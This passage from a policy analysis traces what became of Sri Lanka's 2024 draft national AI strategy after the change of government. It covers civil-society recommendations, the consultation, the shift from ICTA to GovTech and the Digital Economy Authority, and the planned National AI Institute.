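Three of Access Now's recommendations concerned personal data. It warned that treating data as "a strategic asset" would infringe people's privacy unless developers built in protection from the start. It wanted to prohibit fully automated decisions with legal or significant effects, and to let people oppose them and seek redress. It isn't clear how the two proposals fit together, since people would have nothing to oppose if the prohibition worked. Access Now also wanted a right to an explanation that covered decisions made largely by machine.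 It cited a British system for detecting welfare fraud that showed bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality, even though a human made the final decision.

This last proposal would close the gap in the welfare example. It is also broader than the EU data protection rule that Access Now offered as a model, which covers only fully automated decisions.

In its remaining two recommendations, Access Now asked for an office for public consultation that would take feedback continuously, in several languages and formats, and guarantee a response. It also asked for a legal framework to hold companies accountable for their AI products through impact assessments and regular reports.

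### Could Sri Lanka manage stricter rules?

Chandana, who served on one of the committee's sub-committees, gave a fuller defence of light early rules than the committee did. He argued that Sri Lanka lacked the capacity to enforce a comprehensive AI law. Even the EU had to revise its AI Act substantially after the rise of generative AI, and it still had trouble implementing the law. He preferred "soft law", or non-binding guidance and standards, combined with existing legislation. The consumer protection authority, for example, could treat unexplained price discrimination by an algorithm as an unfair trade practice. Applying existing laws would show where the real gaps were.

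Like Access Now, he favoured public registers of government AI systems and thought people should learn which data and factors had influenced a decision about them and how to appeal. They disagree mainly over whether Parliament should require these things now.

Chandana's argument is persuasive for private companies. A small firm that uses AI to sort its stock shouldn't have to pay for an audit, and Sri Lanka has few people who could check one. The argument is much weaker for the government's own systems. Ministers could order departments to register their AI systems and explain decisions, which would require no new regulator and cost businesses nothing. The Daily FT column *Importance of AI governance* proposed something similar, with mandatory policies on AI use for public institutions and a risk-based national framework. The draft would have been better if it had made a few such rules a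 condition of the first-year pilots.

### The missing white paper on legislation

In 2025, Romesh Ranawana, who had chaired the original committee and by then chaired the new government's AI Advisory Committee, told a business forum that a white paper on AI legislation would appear within two to three months. The Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka to unveil AI legislative roadmap in coming months* reported that the white paper would set out how to fill the gaps in existing laws. The draft's first-year legal study was meant to do roughly the same thing.

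The white paper does not appear to have been published by December 2026. The cyber security law that the draft also relied on had still not been enacted in mid-November, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Moves Closer to Long-Awaited Cybersecurity Legislation After Years of Stalling* (2026). Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026) reports that the Cabinet has approved the drafting of a Digital Economy Bill that will deal partly with AI, though the bill's main purpose is to create new institutions for digital policy.

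## What happened to the draft after the change of government?

The Cabinet approved the strategy before the public had a chance to comment on it. On 26 August 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, it agreed to President Wickremesinghe's proposal "to implement the national strategy on artificial intelligence" (Sri Lanka's Cabinet of Ministers, *Cabinet Decisions taken at the Cabinet Meeting conducted on 26-08-2024*, 2024). Twelve days later, the Ministry of Technology invited comments on the same strategy as a draft.

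Anura Kumara Dissanayake's new government extended the consultation, brought back many of the same experts and then handed the work of formulating a national AI strategy to a state agency. No final version appears to have been published by December 2026.

### The consultation

The committee had asked for several months of public comment, and the ministry allowed four. DataGuidance reported that people could email their views until 6 January 2025. Dissanayake won the presidency on 21 September, during the comment period, so anyone who commented in October was writing to a government that might not want the strategy. His coalition, the National People's Power (NPP), won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in November. The Ministry of Digital Economy was created on 18 November and took over the draft.

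The new ministry continued work on the draft. It held a consultation event with UNDP near Colombo on 9 January 2025, three days after the original deadline. Romesh Ranawana, the committee's chair, presented the strategy, and speakers from UNDP, UNESCO and the think tank LIRNEasia discussed safeguards, ethics and risks. Participants then worked in groups on subjects such as education, health and governance, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Shaping Sri Lanka's AI Future*.

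The deputy minister of digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, set 14 March as the deadline for comments and said the committee would then prepare the final draft. In practice, this extended the consultation that had begun in September, giving people just over six months in total to comment, although News 1st's *Public Opinions On AI National Policy Submissions* (2025) presented it as the start of a consultation on a national AI "policy". Access Now had dated its submission on the last day of the original period.

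The government held a long consultation on the draft, with at least one well-attended event, but it does not appear to have published the number of responses, a summary of them or a revised text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any comment changed the draft. The ministry could still fix this easily by publishing the submissions with a short reply to each main point.

### A larger digital programme

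Dissanayake took the digital economy portfolio and made Hans Wijayasuriya his chief adviser on it. In February 2025 he chaired a parliamentary committee that arranged a workshop to brief every member on the government's digital plans, according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Workshop to Inform Members of Parliament on Government's Upcoming Digital Economic Programme* (2025). AI therefore came under a more powerful minister than most subjects did, but as president he had little time for any one subject.

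The NPP had entered the election with its own digital policy, DOIT 5.0. The Ministry of Digital Economy derived several six-year targets from it: an IT industry worth 5 billion US dollars, an IT workforce of 200,000, up from 85,000, and growth in cashless transactions from about 3.5 billion to 15 billion dollars. These targets are much easier to check than most of the AI draft's aims.

The headline aim was to raise the digital economy to 15% of GDP in five years. Wijayasuriya put the current share at 3–5%, according to Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka emphasizes AI for digital economy growth*. To reach 15%, the share would have to grow by about 25% a year from 5%, or about 38% a year from 3%. This is extremely ambitious. Progress will also be hard to verify, because the starting figure is uncertain and officials could get closer to the target by counting more kinds of business as digital.

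The committee had treated AI as a field that needed its own strategy and national centre. Wijayasuriya instead described AI as something used throughout the digital programme, including in the digital identity system, the National Data Exchange and the government's data registries. There is a good argument for this, since an AI system for public services is of little use if departments can't share accurate records. But it also makes it less clear who is responsible for AI, and especially for its risks.

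In February 2026 the Cabinet approved 50 million dollars in World Bank financing for a digital transformation project, according to the Daily FT's *Cabinet clears $ 50 m World Bank financing for digital transformation project* (2026). The project is part of the wider Digital Economy Strategy for 2025–2030 and aims to modernise public services through digital platforms.

### From an expert committee to a state agency

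In February 2025, a month before the consultation closed, ICTA (2025) announced an AI Advisory Committee. Ranawana was chair again, and eight of the 13 listed members had sat on the main committee that wrote the draft. The new committee's work had nine "pillars", all of which the 2024 draft had covered: infrastructure, data, skills, public awareness, research, start-ups, adoption by companies, regulation, and AI tools for government.

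ICTA gave the new committee a "pivotal role in implementing Sri Lanka's AI Strategy" and the job of overseeing the formulation of AI policies. It was odd to talk of implementing the strategy while the public could still comment on it. The committee may have expected only small changes, naturally enough if most of its members had helped write the draft.

The committee lasted about four months. On 24 June ICTA announced that it would be dissolved and that ICTA itself would run the national AI work for the time being. The reasons and the new arrangements are in ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025). Two new bodies would eventually take over:

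- GovTech, a government-owned company, would carry out digital projects.
- The Digital Economy Authority (DEA) would set policy and govern the sector, once Parliament had passed a law to create it.

ICTA explained that AI work needed executives and permanent staff, and said it would hire some of the committee's experts as advisers. This was reasonable, because the 2024 draft had suffered from relying on volunteers and UNDP staff. But ICTA was a strange choice to run AI work, because the Cabinet had agreed on 27 January to liquidate it, according to the Daily FT's *GovTech to take over ICTA role* (2025). ICTA set up the advisory committee three weeks after that decision and took charge of AI five months after it. Staff who expect their employer to close are poorly placed to begin long projects, and the upheaval may also help explain why Ranawana's promised white paper on AI legislation did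 not appear.

#### What "formulation" implies

The first task on ICTA's new list was the "formulation of the National AI & Data Strategy", along with policy, legislative and institutional frameworks. The word "formulation" suggests that officials thought Sri Lanka still needed a strategy, since ICTA's task would otherwise have been to carry out the 2024 text. The addition of "Data" suggests a somewhat different scope.

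ICTA may not have meant to start from scratch. Around the same time, Wijayasuriya said in The Sunday Times' *Building a robust AI future* that a National AI Policy was at "an advanced stage of preparation" after public consultation, and that the advisory committee had led the work. This policy could be a revision of the 2024 draft, the only AI text on which the government is known to have consulted in that period. It could also be a shorter statement of principles to accompany the new strategy. It is difficult to tell because officials used "policy" and "strategy" loosely and neither document appears to be public.

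### Did Sri Lanka adopt the strategy?

Wickremesinghe's Cabinet approved the strategy, and Dissanayake's does not appear to have done so.

The August 2024 decision is stronger evidence than most of the press coverage. In the published summary, ministers approved implementation without conditions and did not mention a consultation. They expected the strategy to make Sri Lanka a regional AI hub by 2030. The Daily FT column *Time for AI to make inroads in Sri Lanka* (2026) relied on this decision when it stated that the Cabinet had "officially approved" the strategy, and it questioned the limited progress in the two years since.

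But Ranawana had written in the foreword that adoption would follow the public comments, and the ministry still opened the text for comment as a draft after the Cabinet decision. Perhaps ministers approved the general plan and expected officials to settle the details later. With an election so close, they also had a political reason to hurry. The Cabinet could not have approved a text that reflected the consultation, because it had not begun.

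The new government's documents are vaguer. In its performance report for 2024, the Ministry of Digital Economy wrote that Sri Lanka "has introduced" a national AI strategy. It gave 25 March 2024 as the date of Cabinet approval for the digital economy strategy, but it gave no date for the AI strategy and left out the one in August. The ministry had used the same wording in an earlier progress report, so the passage is not evidence of a new decision.

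Two press reports from 2025 probably describe the 2024 draft as if it were a new, finished strategy. In August the Sunday Times referred to a "recently released" government strategy, but its description closely matches the draft, with the same vision, seven core principles, Responsible AI Framework and National Centre for AI. In December the journalist Madhusha Thavapalakumar wrote in an accountancy magazine that the government had "unveiled" its strategy that year. She gave no date and cited no document, and the strategy she described also had a national AI centre.

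The government's own officials, who were in a better position to know, had described the work as unfinished only weeks before the Sunday Times report, though the government may still have released a nearly identical text in 2025. In July 2025, Dissanayake's Cabinet formally approved the implementation of a comparable document, the national cyber protection strategy for 2025–2029, as reported in the Daily FT's *National Cyber Protection Strategy 2025-2029 gets Cabinet approval* (2025). No such decision on an AI strategy is known up to December 2026.

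An earlier government approved the strategy, but it is not the current government's adopted policy. The approval may technically still stand, since the new Cabinet is not known to have revoked it, although officials have not treated it as final.

### New institutions, mostly still on paper

In May 2025 the Cabinet agreed to create GovTech, and by 2026 the company was operating with Wijayasuriya as chairman. The DEA has moved much more slowly because it needs a law. Ministers first approved drafting that law in January 2025, and in June 2026 they instructed the government's legal draftsman to write a Digital Economy Bill.

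The bill would create institutions with legal powers over digital policy, technology projects, regulation and enforcement. The Daily FT's *Cabinet directs Legal Draftsman to prepare Digital Economy Bill* (2026) reports that ministers also want them to attract skilled staff, involve private companies and support AI. Neither that report nor Xinhua's mentions new rights for people affected by AI decisions.

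Under the 2024 draft, the National Centre for AI would have chosen projects and then judged its own results. Separating GovTech from the DEA could solve this problem, because the DEA could set the rules and check GovTech's work. For now the separation is incomplete, because Wijayasuriya both advises the President on digital policy and chairs the company that carries it out.

#### The National AI Institute

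The government now also plans a National AI Institute. The Lanka Education and Research Network, which links universities and research bodies, organised a consultation on it in 2026. According to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Steering the Nation on the AI Path*, Weeraratne told the meeting that Sri Lanka had historically lacked a central body to bring together AI work by government, universities and companies. This is good evidence that the National Centre for AI was never set up.

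The institute would give researchers shared access to powerful computers and local data sets. It would also help build what Weeraratne called "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that suit Sri Lanka's needs and depend less on foreign companies. SLT-Mobitel, a large telecommunications company, has promised to join as a founding member and provide infrastructure. The institute was still "in the development phase" in late July, according to the Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka's AI future* (2026).

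The committee wanted a centre to run the strategy across government, whereas the planned institute looks more like a partnership for research and computing, with a forum for discussing policy. If the institute opens in this form, most of the government work meant for the centre will go undone unless GovTech or the DEA does it.

#### AI Week 2026

The ministry, GovTech and SLT-Mobitel planned Sri Lanka AI Week for 28 September to 4 October 2026, with an international conference, a technology exhibition and awards. It followed a national AI exhibition and summit in 2025. According to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Sri Lanka AI Week 2026 Officially Announced to Accelerate National Digital Transformation* (2026), Weeraratne said at the press conference that Sri Lanka should produce AI and not only consume it, and again mentioned plans for the institute.

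Events like this can help local firms find customers and partners. But they are weak evidence that a national strategy is working, because a ministry can hold an exhibition without a strategy. The organisers' hope of making the country "South Asia's premier AI technology hub" also looks distant. The Daily FT columnist noted that Boston Consulting Group's *AI Maturity Matrix 2026* did not place Sri Lanka in even the lowest of its four categories. The criticism may be slightly unfair, because the group covered only about 75 economies and may not have assessed Sri Lanka at all.

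### What became of the main proposals?

| Proposal in the 2024 draft | What happened later | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Centre for AI | Government planned a National AI Institute with a different role | Not created; partial replacement planned |
| Sinhala and Tamil language models and open data sets | ICTA took on data sets for speech recognition and text-to-speech in June 2025 | Narrower project; no known results |
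| Chatbots for government information | ICTA took on an AI-based Government Information Center in three languages | Planned; no known launch |
| Foreign partnerships and use of Singapore's AI Verify | Ministry signed an agreement with AI Singapore in July 2025 | Partnership agreed; no known use of AI Verify |
| AI education in schools | Previous Cabinet approved AI societies in 100 schools in August 2024 | Pilot approved; outcome unclear |
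| Compulsory AI ethics course for all public employees | Government began introductory workshops for staff officers in 2025 | Partly begun, on a much smaller scale |

The Singapore agreement is the clearest completed step. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, agreed to cooperate with Sri Lanka on advice, training and knowledge sharing. *Sri Lanka and Singapore Sign MoU on Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (High Commission of Sri Lanka, Singapore, 2025) did not list specific projects, funding amounts or deadlines.

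The Presidential Secretariat also held AI workshops, first for its own staff officers and then for the ministries of education and finance, and planned to reach the remaining ministries. The workshops were meant to raise awareness and encourage a positive attitude to AI, and they fall well short of the compulsory ethics course the committee had wanted.

The projects in the table may not all be results of the draft, since similar projects can have other causes. Wickremesinghe had named Singapore as a model in 2023, before the committee first met. Any government that wanted to use AI to talk to its citizens would need Sinhala and Tamil data, with or without the draft. ICTA did not cite the draft when it listed its new tasks.

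The school pilot has the most direct link to the draft. The Ministry of Digital Economy described the 100-school pilot as part of the AI strategy for 2024–2028 while the committee was still writing the draft. The two therefore came out of the same programme, and the finished draft can't have been the pilot's original cause. According to *Sri Lanka to introduce AI education in 100 schools as pilot project* (de Silva, 2024), Cabinet approved the pilot on 21 August 2024. Ministers approved the strategy itself five days later.

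The draft is more likely to have had influence through the people involved. Eight members of the old committee joined the new one, and the new committee's workstreams then passed to ICTA. The eight probably brought ideas from the draft with them, though they may have held many of those ideas before they wrote it. A project proposal or Cabinet paper that cited the draft to justify spending would be much better evidence of its influence.
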